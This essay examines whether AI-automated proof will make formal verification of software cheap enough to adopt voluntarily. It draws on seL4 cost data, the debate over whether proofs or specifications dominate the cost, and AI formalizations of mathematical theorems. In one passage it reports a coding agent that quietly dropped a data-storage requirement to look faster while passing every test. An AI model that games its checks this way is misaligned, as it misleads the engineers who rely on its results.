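# Whether AI-automated proof could make formal verification cheap enough to adopt voluntarily

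## What it costs to prove software correct

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets a stated specification for every input the specification covers. Researchers first tried it on operating systems in the 1970s, and by the 2010s they had verified programs including a C compiler, an operating system kernel and a file system. Almost all commercial software is still unverified because the proofs take specialists years to write. Since 2024 many researchers have argued that AI can write the proofs instead, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects verification to go mainstream as a result. If that is right, firms might verify their software because it pays, and governments would have less need for a mandate (a legal or otherwise binding requirement to verify a product before it goes on sale). Much depends on how the cost breaks down, since writing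 the proof is only part of it.

### A sorting routine and its specification

A programmer would normally test a routine that sorts numbers in ascending order by giving it 3, 1, 2, checking that it returns 1, 2, 3, and then trying a few awkward cases. Those tests cover only some of the infinitely many possible lists. Verification proves that the routine works for every list, but someone must first define precisely what "sorted" means.

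That precise statement is the specification. A natural first attempt is "each number in the output is no larger than the next". A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this perfectly, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. So the specification must add that the output holds the same items as the input, each as many times as before. (Without the last few words, a routine could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3.) For an input x and an output y of length n, the full requirement is:

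y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and y is a rearrangement of x.

Even this specification leaves things out. It sets no limit on running time, so a routine that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers still satisfies it. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, it does not require two Smiths to stay in their original order, though another program may rely on that. The difference between what a specification requires and what its users want is called the specification gap. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that mathematics cannot close this gap completely because users' expectations are informal.

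Suppose the routine takes the items one at a time and inserts each at its proper place in a growing output list. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the output list is in order and holds exactly the first k items. This is true at k = 0, when the list is empty. If it is true after k steps, then putting the next item between the smaller ones and the larger ones keeps it true after k + 1. It is therefore true after the last step, when it is equivalent to the specification, for lists of every length.

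A proof checker is a small program that accepts such an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, which is why Kleppmann considers writing proofs a good use of language models. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But the checker doesn't assess whether the specification is any good, so it would also accept a valid proof about the empty-list routine.

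### The tools, and what they take for granted

People write proofs with two kinds of software. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person writes the proof as a script, and the software checks it and fills in small steps. An automatic verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, works from annotations that the programmer adds to the code, including invariants like the one above. It turns them into proof obligations, which are mathematical claims that must all hold for the verification to succeed, and tries to prove them automatically.

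In his lecture slides *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) says the first method can prove full correctness even for systems with infinitely many states, and lists its great demand for labour as the drawback. The second method is only partly automated. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, notes that even fully automated provers need people to supply invariants, adjust settings or rephrase theorems into a form the tool can handle.

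Every proof also depends on a trusted base, the things it assumes are correct: the proof checker, the specification, any unverified code underneath, and the environment model. The environment model is a formal description of the hardware, operating system or surroundings the program is assumed to run in. For example, a proof about the sorting routine might assume that numbers can be any size. Real processors limit their size, so a comparison that subtracts one number from another can overflow and give the wrong answer, and the routine can fail even though the proof is valid.

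### seL4 and the items on the bill

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges and keeps other programs apart. Later efforts are usually compared with it, including AI agents' proof of the small kernel xv6. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the first seL4 proof in July 2009. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, it took 200,000 lines of Isabelle script to verify 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

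*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work. The table lists its figures for seven items of cost. A person-year is the work of one person for one year.

| Item | What it involves | Effort on seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Settling what the program must do and must never do | No separate figure; partly in the 2 person-years of design and prototyping |
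| Writing the specification | Putting those decisions into mathematics | About 0.5 person-years |
| Modelling the environment | Describing the hardware and the programming language formally | No separate figure; partly in 9 person-years of tools and frameworks |
| Writing the proof | Finding invariants and arguing every step | 11 person-years |
| Auditing the result | Reading the specification and assumptions to see whether they fit the need | No figure |
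| Maintenance | Repairing the proof whenever the code changes | From 2–3 days to 2 person-years per change |
| Designing for proof | Writing code in a form that a proof can handle | No separate figure; part of the cost shows up as lost speed |

The proof took eleven person-years, far more than any other item, and most of that time went into finding invariants, the properties that are always true inside the kernel. The first stage, which connected the abstract specification to a detailed design, took eight person-years, 80% of which went into invariants. The second stage, from the design down to the C code, took three.

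The specification took half a person-year to write, but that figure excludes later corrections. A slide from NICTA (2010) lists 160 bugs in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Failed proof attempts exposed mistakes in the specification, so much of the work of getting it right took place during the proof. Even if a machine takes over the proof, someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong each time a failed attempt exposes a mistake.

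There is no cost figure for auditing. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* explains that because a machine checks the proof, people need to scrutinise only the high-level specification with its properties, and the lowest-level model. For seL4 in 2010, the assumptions included a correct compiler and linker, correct assembly and start-up code, proper handling of the processor's caches, and working hardware. The team later spent about two person-years proving that the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, though the hardware does. Heiser adds that the proof still applies only to a single processor core and does not rule out information leaks through timing.

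The effort needed to maintain the proof depended on the kind of change. A small local optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify. Interrupts and a fuller treatment of memory took several months to build and one and a half to two person-years to re-prove. The change that needed the most proof work for its size was a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages. It touched less than 5% of the code but broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on, and re-proving took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. However, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in verified code.

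Designing the kernel for proof did not make it more work to build. The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a high-level language, before the C version, and the whole kernel took 2.2 person-years, while Pistachio, a comparable unverified kernel, took about 6. But the team gave up speed. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles on the verified path, when the best unverified version took 188. The kernel's guaranteed response time to interrupts was about ten times longer than the team thought achievable, because the faster design would have required many more invariants, most of them hard to prove.

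### Reconciling the published figures

Published estimates of the effort behind seL4 include 25, 20, 12 and 11 person-years, and all four are defensible. The 25 covers the whole project, including design, implementation and, in Klein's account, exploratory work that the team later threw away. The 2014 accounts total 22.7 person-years, with 2.2 for the kernel and 20.5 for the verification. The 20.5, usually quoted as 20, includes 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The proof specific to this kernel took 11, or about 12 in the 2010 accounts, which probably count the specifications as well.

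Kleppmann's often-repeated "half a person-day" per line of code comes from dividing 20 person-years by 8,700 lines. Excluding the work on reusable tools lowers the figure to a little over a quarter of a person-day.

The dollar figures are less consistent. Klein put the cost at $700 per line for all 25 person-years and under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel. The 2014 paper gives $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years. Although the two lower figures are close, they cover different work and imply different costs per person-year, around $250,000 for Klein's and around $140,000 for the 2014 paper's. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 blog post by Gernot Heiser, who worked on the kernel, gives a figure of "less than $400". He described it as excluding one-off investment in tools, but the $362 in the paper he was summarising includes that investment. Without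 the tools, the 2014 rate comes to about $220 per line.

The team often compared these numbers with $1,000 per line, a rule of thumb for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. (Their 2009 paper misprinted the figure as $10,000, which they corrected in 2014. Any claim that conventional certification of seL4 would have cost $87 million comes from that error.) Klein took the $1,000 figure from Hart (2004), *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World*. Hart worked for Green Hills Software, a vendor of certified operating systems. The figure includes evaluation and certification, which seL4's $362 does not, and Klein himself called the comparison "not entirely fair". It is reasonable evidence that proof can compete with the most expensive conventional assurance, but very few firms buy assurance at that level.

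Everyone else would compare the cost of verified software with that of ordinary good engineering. Klein and colleagues put it at about five times as much, while Heiser's blog post put seL4 at two to three times the cost of Pistachio. The estimates differ mostly because they compare different quantities. The first divides the 20 person-years spent on verification by the 4 that a standard estimating tool gives for an unverified kernel of this size. The second compares the 13.7 person-years spent on the kernel and its proof, excluding the proof tools, with Pistachio's 6, a ratio of 2.3.

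### How effort grows with size

Studies by the seL4 team suggest that doubling a program's length roughly quadruples the cost of verifying it. A price per line taken from one program would therefore underestimate the cost of verifying a longer one.

They built up the result in three steps. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Specifications Better than Function Points for Code Sizing*, found that the length of a formal specification rises in proportion to the length of the code. Staples, Jeffery, Andronick and colleagues (2014) examined nine projects connected with the kernel proof and found that effort in person-weeks rises in proportion to lines of proof. The third step broke the pattern. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, measured 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a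 proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement proved. If s is the size of the statement, P the length of its proof and E the effort, then

P ≈ a·s² and E ≈ b·P, so E ≈ a·b·s².

The constants a and b differ considerably between projects. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the three studies did not measure quite the same things. The quadratic fit is also usually much weaker unless researchers first remove unnecessary detail from the statements. A broader study of some 200 Isabelle developments found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those. The formula describes past proofs of a certain kind and is not suitable for quoting a price.

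A quadratic relationship between specification size and proof effort explains why proof engineers care so much about keeping things small and separate. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules reduces the effort from n² to k·(n/k)², or n²/k, so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort of one block. Heiser, who gives this calculation, calls it highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. A microkernel also has little internal modularity to exploit.

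The curve also undermines a popular statistic, the number of proof lines per line of code, which was 23 for seL4. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) objects that such ratios make sense only between quantities that grow in proportion, and proof and code do not. The ratio varies even within one project. For a file system called BilbyFs, the team proved one operation of 300 lines with 5,700 lines of proof (19 to 1) and another of 200 lines with 1,800 (9 to 1). BilbyFs is also evidence that design can reduce verification effort without AI. It is written in Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler generates both the C code and a proof that the C is faithful to the source. Klein and colleagues estimate that this saves a third to a half of the verification effort, though they had verified only two of the file system's operations.

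If the length of machine-written proofs also grows with the square of the specification's size, cutting the price of a line of proof by a factor of 100 would let a firm verify a specification only ten times as large for the same money.

### What would have to fall

According to Kleppmann, bugs in most systems cost less than the proof that would remove them. Part of the reason is that much of the harm falls on users or third parties rather than on the firm that made the software. A firm deciding voluntarily whether to verify its software will compare the full cost of the proof with only the part of the loss it would bear itself.

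The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much verification effort would have to fall to match conventional development. The team estimated that a second, similar kernel built with the existing tools would take 8 person-years, including 6 for verification. A conventional kernel with no assurance would take about 4. Verification would therefore have to take 2 person-years instead of 6, a cut of two-thirds. That seems well within reach of automation, but the comparison favors verification in several ways. It assumes a team that has done the job before, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. It also leaves out years of maintenance. And a kernel is unusually worthwhile to verify because many products can share it; Heiser still thinks seL4's effort is justified only for something so widely reusable.

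An ordinary firm's code changes every week, runs on a lot of unverified software and often has no written specification. AI that writes proofs affects one of the seven costs in the table first. Whether such a firm would pay for verification voluntarily depends on how far that cost falls and how far the other six fall with it.

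## The case that cheap proof will spread without being required

Optimists expect proofs to become far cheaper and also more valuable to the firms that buy them. Martin Kleppmann made this argument in December 2025, and Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, extended it two months later in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). De Moura has a stake in the outcome, since he is a vice president at Amazon Web Services and chief architect of the organization that develops Lean, according to Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026).

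### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann says proofs are expensive because writing them takes PhD-level training. By late 2025, language models could write proof scripts in several languages with a specialist guiding them, and he extrapolates that proof writing will be fully automated within a few years.

Because the proof checker rejects invented steps, a model can be useful even if it usually fails. Suppose it finds a valid proof once in fifty independent attempts. If a person had to check each attempt, the model would be useless. With a proof checker, it still needs fifty tries on average, but nobody has to look at the failures. If the code doesn't meet its specification, though, every attempt fails, and someone has to find out why.

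Kleppmann's other argument concerns demand. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a shorter version for his mailing list, he points out that a programmer who generates code with AI and then reviews it carefully by hand saves little time. With a proof, the programmer could read the specification instead of the code, just as programmers already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. He suspects the last obstacle will be culture, because engineers will have to notice that a method they dismissed as impractical now works.

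De Moura adds that human review was never a strong defence. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts AI-written changes without reading them, though not in code he cares about. Karpathy's example partly undercuts Kleppmann's point, because proof saves money on review only for firms that still review carefully. A firm that has already stopped reading its code would benefit from a proof only if it prevented losses.

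### Verification as more than a tax

De Moura argues that once AI can generate verified code as easily as unverified code, verification will no longer add extra work to development, and firms will save the time they now spend on testing and qualification. He therefore considers outdated what he says is the common view, that only safety-critical systems can justify that work. He expects months of testing to shrink to hours for a company that supplies machine-learning routines for new hardware, and suggests that years of certification work for aircraft, cars and medical devices could shrink to weeks. He offers no measured case of either, and the second also depends on certification bodies accepting a proof in place of the evidence they ask for now.

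Proofs might also let agents work faster. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test. If the agent had been required to prove that stored data can be read back, the proof would have failed at once. With a check like that, engineers could let agents try much bolder optimizations than they would otherwise accept.

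De Moura's third benefit is that each verified open-source component becomes what he calls a permanent public good. Anyone can audit its proofs, build on it, or replace its code while keeping the guarantee. He wants to rebuild foundational software this way, starting with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines and compilers. Components proved against a shared specification would also fit together by construction, whereas testing two components separately doesn't show whether they work together.

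When many users share a piece of software, the cost of verifying it is divided among them, which is also why a microkernel is worth verifying. But economists expect markets to undersupply public goods, since whoever pays for one captures only a small part of the benefit. AI companies may produce some of these proofs themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, though this is mainly evidence of how far costs have fallen. If AI companies did verify such libraries, the firms that use them would get verified code without having to decide to adopt it.

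### A slow program as the specification

All of this assumes that somebody has written a specification. De Moura thinks writing one is easier than writing the optimized program, and he suggests using an inefficient but obviously correct program as the specification for an efficient one.

For the sorting routine, the user and the AI first write the simplest program they can think of, which tries each rearrangement of the input and returns the first one that is in order. A reader can see that the program is correct because it considers only rearrangements of the input and checks that the one it returns is in order. But it is too slow to use, since a list of twenty items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements.

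The AI then writes a fast version. It might split the list in half, sort each half in the same way and merge the results, which takes fewer than a hundred comparisons for twenty items. Finally the AI proves that the two programs always agree:

for every list x, fast(x) = slow(x).

Once the proof checker accepts a proof that the fast program is equivalent to the slow one, the user has to trust only the slow program, which is a few lines long and written in a language that programmers already read. If the AI later finds a faster method, it proves that the new code is equivalent to the same slow program, so the specification doesn't change. De Moura reported in February 2026 that an agent had written and verified a plain Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and that work was under way on a faster version with a proof of equivalence.

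Requiring the fast program to return the same outputs as the slow one can be too strict. If the programs sort customer records by surname, the fast one must put two Smiths in the same order as the slow one, even if nobody cares about that order. The requirement also doesn't cover differences in speed or in what information the programs leak. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key. It passes every test and would also pass an equivalence proof, so the specification has to state the timing requirement separately.

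A bigger difficulty is that few large programs have a version that is obviously correct. The seL4 team, for example, proved that their C code matched a detailed design, which *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* describes as essentially Haskell code. Had the team accepted that design as the specification, they could have skipped eight of the proof's eleven person-years. But then no proof would have exposed the design's bugs, and the C code would have had to reproduce any that remained.

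*lf-lean*, an evaluation of AI on verified software engineering, extends the idea to whole classes of task. When the job is to translate, optimize or refactor existing code, "correct" can mean that the new code behaves as the old code did. One general definition then covers every instance, so nobody has to write a new specification for each. This suits a firm with a lot of old code, if it accepts that the new code will keep any bugs in the old.

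### The evidence from mathematics

De Moura regards verifying software as mathematics, and the most striking evidence that proofs have become cheap comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI agents formalized two enormous proofs, rewriting them in Lean in enough detail for the proof checker to confirm every step.

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalizing it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that keeps a shared map of the statements still to be proved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally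 commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the run's six billion output tokens would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. That is a little over two cents per line of proof, excluding failed attempts and the researchers' time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wonders in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), whether Anthropic spent more than the £1 million he has over five years to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem. His project also includes contributions to Lean's mathematics library and a guide for human readers, which he doubts Anthropic will produce.

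The second proof was the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In one case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, a published argument was flawed and the team had to prove the result another way. This makes the exercise more like verifying software, which usually contains mistakes.

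Sceptics object that mathematicians had already agreed on what to prove. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and Anthropic could confirm by machine that its statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. No library holds an agreed statement of what a company's payroll system should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a firm that verifies software, find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the main constraint becomes specifying, modelling and choosing the right assumptions.

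The agents also had a published proof to follow, of a theorem that Buzzard was already 99.9% sure was true. This difference matters less now, because OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of a new result, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the result is correct, though they find the accompanying explanation mostly incomprehensible.

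On the need for an agreed statement, the optimists reply that specifications are the easier part. Kleppmann considers writing one far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and de Moura suggests using slow programs as specifications. The Fermat run offers some further support by showing that machines can write precise statements in bulk. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and usually checked one another's before starting work, which caught several false ones early. But the rest of the project also tests those statements, since a false one can't be proved and an irrelevant one doesn't help reach the goal. The top-level statement has no such test, and for a payroll system it would run to many pages.

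Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, also let agents choose what to specify. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in one of them, a drone autopilot. The bugs show that some of the specifications were useful, but the number of theorems is little evidence of whether the specifications cover what users need.

### Can proof replace review?

Mathematicians have also begun to test Kleppmann's claim about review. To check a proof with 13 million lines of Lean, Buzzard compiled the code, ran a tool that checks the theorem's statement, and asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned roughly 100 lines, and he inspected those instead of reading the whole proof. Kleppmann hopes programmers will be able to review proofs with similarly little reading.

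New theorems take more work because their statements are new too. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the formal versions differ from the informal ones, sometimes significantly. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard accepts that such code gives an important signal, but only after some tests. Nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

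Mathematicians also review code for reasons other than correctness. The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library do not accept reviews by AI, and The Next Web reports that they are reluctant to review AI-written submissions themselves. A team formalizing a result on sphere packing wanted code that other people could build on. It threw away a company's AI-generated code because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again, which the team did with plenty of help from AI. De Moura's shared libraries would also have to be easy to build on, at least in their specifications and interfaces. A firm that can regenerate its own code at any time has less reason to care whether others can build on it.

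### Cheaper for the firm, and worth more to it

The argument for voluntary adoption combines two claims that could turn out differently: that the cost of verification falls, and that the benefit to the firm rises. Let L be the expected loss from the bugs that a proof would remove, s the share of that loss the firm bears itself, R its savings on review, testing and qualification, and C the full cost of verification, including the specification, auditing and upkeep. A firm that follows its own interest will verify when

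s·L + R > C.

A fall in C may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the bugs in a product cause $100,000 of harm, of which the firm bears $20,000. Verification costs $200,000, including $170,000 for the proof. If the proof becomes free, verification still costs $30,000, which is far less than the total harm but more than the firm's share. The firm will verify only if doing so also saves it more than $10,000 on review and testing. The formalizations of 2026 are strong evidence about the largest part of C, but they provide hardly any about R, for which the optimists rely mainly on examples of what could happen.

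Heiser made an earlier version of the argument in 2016, based on cost alone. He wrote that closing the cost gap with ordinary software would leave "no more excuse for not verifying", and he was confident of closing it in a few years. Verifying two operations of the BilbyFs file system had taken 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, down from 1.4 for seL4. A decade later, almost all commercial software remains unverified. But his method automated only the lower part of the proof, while agents now attempt all of it, so his failed forecast is only weak evidence against the new one.

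Kleppmann concedes that bugs are a negative externality, a cost that falls on others, so s in the formula is small. He gives this little weight because verification was too expensive even for a developer who bore the whole loss. That was reasonable when C was enormous, but as verification gets cheaper, a firm's decision to verify will depend on s more often. He also expects the challenge to move to the specification, and to whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He suggests that AI could help by translating between formal and natural language. He grants that subtleties may get lost, but calls this a manageable risk without saying how anyone would manage it.

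De Moura admits that zlib, with its clean published standard, is much simpler than a database or a distributed system. He also accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes value judgments, so someone has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can start a proof.

These concessions make it hard to tell whether culture is the last obstacle. If firms still refused to verify after s·L + R clearly exceeded C, habit would be a good explanation. But R has not been measured, so a firm that declines may have worked out that verification would cost more than it is worth.

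## The case that the specification, and not the proof, is the real cost

Many people who verify software for a living agree that AI is making proofs cheap, but doubt that this alone will get much more software verified. They think specifying the software is the harder work, and that cheaper proofs leave most of that work undone.

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, a firm founded in 2010 that reports more than 100 security engagements. With AI doing much of the proof work, the firm now attempts programs that were out of its reach a few years ago. Tolmach and Klaus also welcome AI as a way to find bugs. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalize a code library and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus object only to treating such a run as evidence that the code is correct, because the formal model and the specification may both be wrong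 if nobody reviews them.

Galois, another verification firm, goes further. It verified cryptographic software for industry over five years, work that Dodds (2022) describes in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which grew out of a talk in late 2024, says that verifying a program with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Enough money would buy a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, because researchers have already verified a smaller compiler. It might not buy a verified web browser, because nobody can say formally what a browser is. Galois expects that if proofs become cheap, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, since "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Even so, Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that AI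 could make verification practical at industrial scale.

Some academics share the concern. Donaldson (2026), of Imperial College London, spent twelve years mainly on verification before he moved to random testing, which found more bugs that developers cared about. He now thinks AI may make proofs that once took extraordinary effort routine, but warns that specifications will need more careful review than ever. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls telling an AI what to build a form of requirements engineering, one of the hardest disciplines in the field. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that researchers who met for a week in September 2025 to discuss specifications could not agree on what the word means.

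*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the cost of specifications already holds back adoption. The seL4 figures don't support this for past work, since the proof took far more effort than the specification, and Galois accepts that proof has been the dominant cost until now. The case therefore rests on a forecast that specification will become the dominant cost, which comes partly from firms that sell expertise in specification.

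### Four tasks under one name

"Writing the specification" covers four kinds of work, and a proof checker can miss a mistake in any of them.

Before a program can be proved correct, someone has to decide what it should do. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. An agent could write a program for either reading and prove it correct. A proof checker would accept both proofs, because it checks each one against a formal specification and not against what the user wanted. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Better translation into formal language doesn't remove this problem. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe, Mauricio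 Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned the common assumption that written requirements contain all the information a formal specification needs.

The next task is to state the decision formally, and people who know exactly what they want can still get this wrong. Lahiri discusses a specification for a program that finds the items two arrays have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats, but not that every shared item appear in the result. An empty list therefore satisfies it, just as one satisfied the first attempt at specifying "sorted". Expert reviewers had nevertheless rated the specification strong. A proof checker can't detect this kind of omission because the weaker statement is still true of the program.

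Modelling the surroundings means writing down what the program can rely on. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several parts of a program access at once. Before proving anything about it, engineers must decide which operations no other part can interrupt, in what order memory operations take effect, and whether a request for more memory can fail. The proof checker confirms that the theorem follows from these assumptions, but it can't check them against the real machine. A mismatch can also arise when an AI translates the program itself into a formal model. A model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed systems, kept old votes in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them.

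Firms can share some of this modelling. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language and calls for one common foundation for each major language. Such foundations would leave each firm less to model, but they could not contain the firm's own requirements.

Finally, someone has to choose abstractions, deciding which details to leave out so that a proof becomes possible. Donaldson's tool GPUVerify looks for data races in programs that run thousands of threads at once on a graphics processor. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Because a race involves only two threads, the tool examines an arbitrary pair under broad assumptions about what the others do to shared memory. This worked for most programs in real benchmark suites but caused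 false alarms when a program's safety depended on values that other threads had written.

A failed proof doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the abstraction is too crude. If the abstraction leaves out something that matters, such as the limited size of numbers on a real processor, the checker may still accept the proof. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that a specification is much harder to write if a proof has to connect it to the program, because the specification loses a level of abstraction. Agents could probably help more with finding a suitable abstraction than with deciding what the program should do, since they can try one abstraction after another and see which lead to a proof.

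### A compression library and a payroll system

How much these tasks cost depends heavily on the program. For a compression library, most of the deciding is over before the project starts. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib, which *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* prints in full, amounts to one line:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d, for every compression level and every input d smaller than 1,024³ bytes.

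Everyone who uses a compression library wants this, but it isn't a complete specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, and the file format needs its own requirements. The size limit is there because the agent found it convenient for the proof, and De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. But a reader can find both weaknesses in a few minutes, and a published standard defines the format.

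Suppose a company wants to verify its payroll system against the rule in its handbook that "overtime is paid at one and a half times the normal rate for hours over 40 a week". Does a public holiday count towards the 40 hours? Which week does a shift belong to if it starts on Sunday night and ends on Monday morning? If an employee gets a raise on Wednesday, which rate is normal? The existing program does something in each case, perhaps because a programmer chose it years ago without asking anyone. To write a specification, the company would have to make these decisions deliberately, and some may need a lawyer.

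The payroll specification would also be long. Specifications of sorting and compression are short because they leave out how the program gets its result, which is most of the difficulty. Much of a payroll program is the rules themselves, so its specification can leave out less. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, says that the formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program, and calls this extreme case "specification inversion". *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* proposes replacing natural-language prompts with unambiguous specifications. Readers raised a related objection, that a good language for such specifications would become "just another programming language".

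### Software with no specification worth proving

Galois thinks payroll is closer to the normal case than zlib. In its experience, the most useful specifications use fairly simple mathematics and help people reason about the system. They describe what happens at a clear boundary, the system's designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels naturally have specifications like this and are the best-known successes of verification, but Galois considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

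When its staff ask clients for a specification, they may get two slides or a 7,000-page document. If they find that the system doesn't match the specification, the client often says that the difference doesn't matter, or that the company changed that part six months ago. Writing a specification with the client doesn't go much better, because the client has never thought about many of the situations it must cover.

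Galois's best evidence is its attempt to formalize PDF for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Although PDF's well-maintained standard and huge supply of examples should have made this easy, Galois could not say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. Users blame the reader when a document won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. After several years, Galois's specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. Cheaper proofs would not have helped, because the obstacle was disagreement about what counts as correct.

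Specifications are sometimes vague on purpose. Donaldson gives the example of shading languages, which programmers use to describe how graphics should look. The languages' designers leave the precision of arithmetic open so that many different graphics processors can comply, which means a program has no single correct image.

Requirements also change. Donaldson quotes DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that real programs need constant modification and that verifying a modified program may be as hard as verifying the original. He thinks their argument would be much weaker if AI can repair proofs automatically. But if a new union contract changes the overtime rule, someone must still decide what the new rule means for Sunday night shifts before an agent can repair anything.

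A firm can therefore have good reasons to decline verification even when the proof is free. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that most of the potential clients it describes had sensibly weighed the costs and benefits and found better uses for their money, and it rejects the idea that engineers are merely ignorant or conservative. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no benefit in a new way to improve reliability, because it didn't win or lose sales on reliability. It did care about compliance testing, which slowed its releases but was necessary to sell at all. Even with a free proof, the payroll company would still pay to write and update the specification, and it might find it cheaper to correct a wrong payslip the next month. Ordinary tests would give the company some benefit from the first day.

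This argument is much stronger against specifying a whole system than against specifying parts of it. Galois itself says that most systems obey some formal specification for some of their core functions. Even the payroll company could require that take-home pay plus deductions always equals gross pay, and that nobody gets two salaries for the same month. Most changes to the handbook wouldn't affect those rules.

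### Testing the optimists' replies

Optimists can build on that concession, because some useful properties need hardly any specification. Programmers who use the safe part of Rust get a guarantee against memory errors without writing a specification for each program. "Never crashes" is also short to specify, although proving it still requires a model of what happens when memory runs out. Whether such properties prevent enough loss to be worth proving is an empirical question, and the answer will vary. A memory error in a widely used library can let an attacker take over a computer, but a payroll system that never crashes can still underpay employees.

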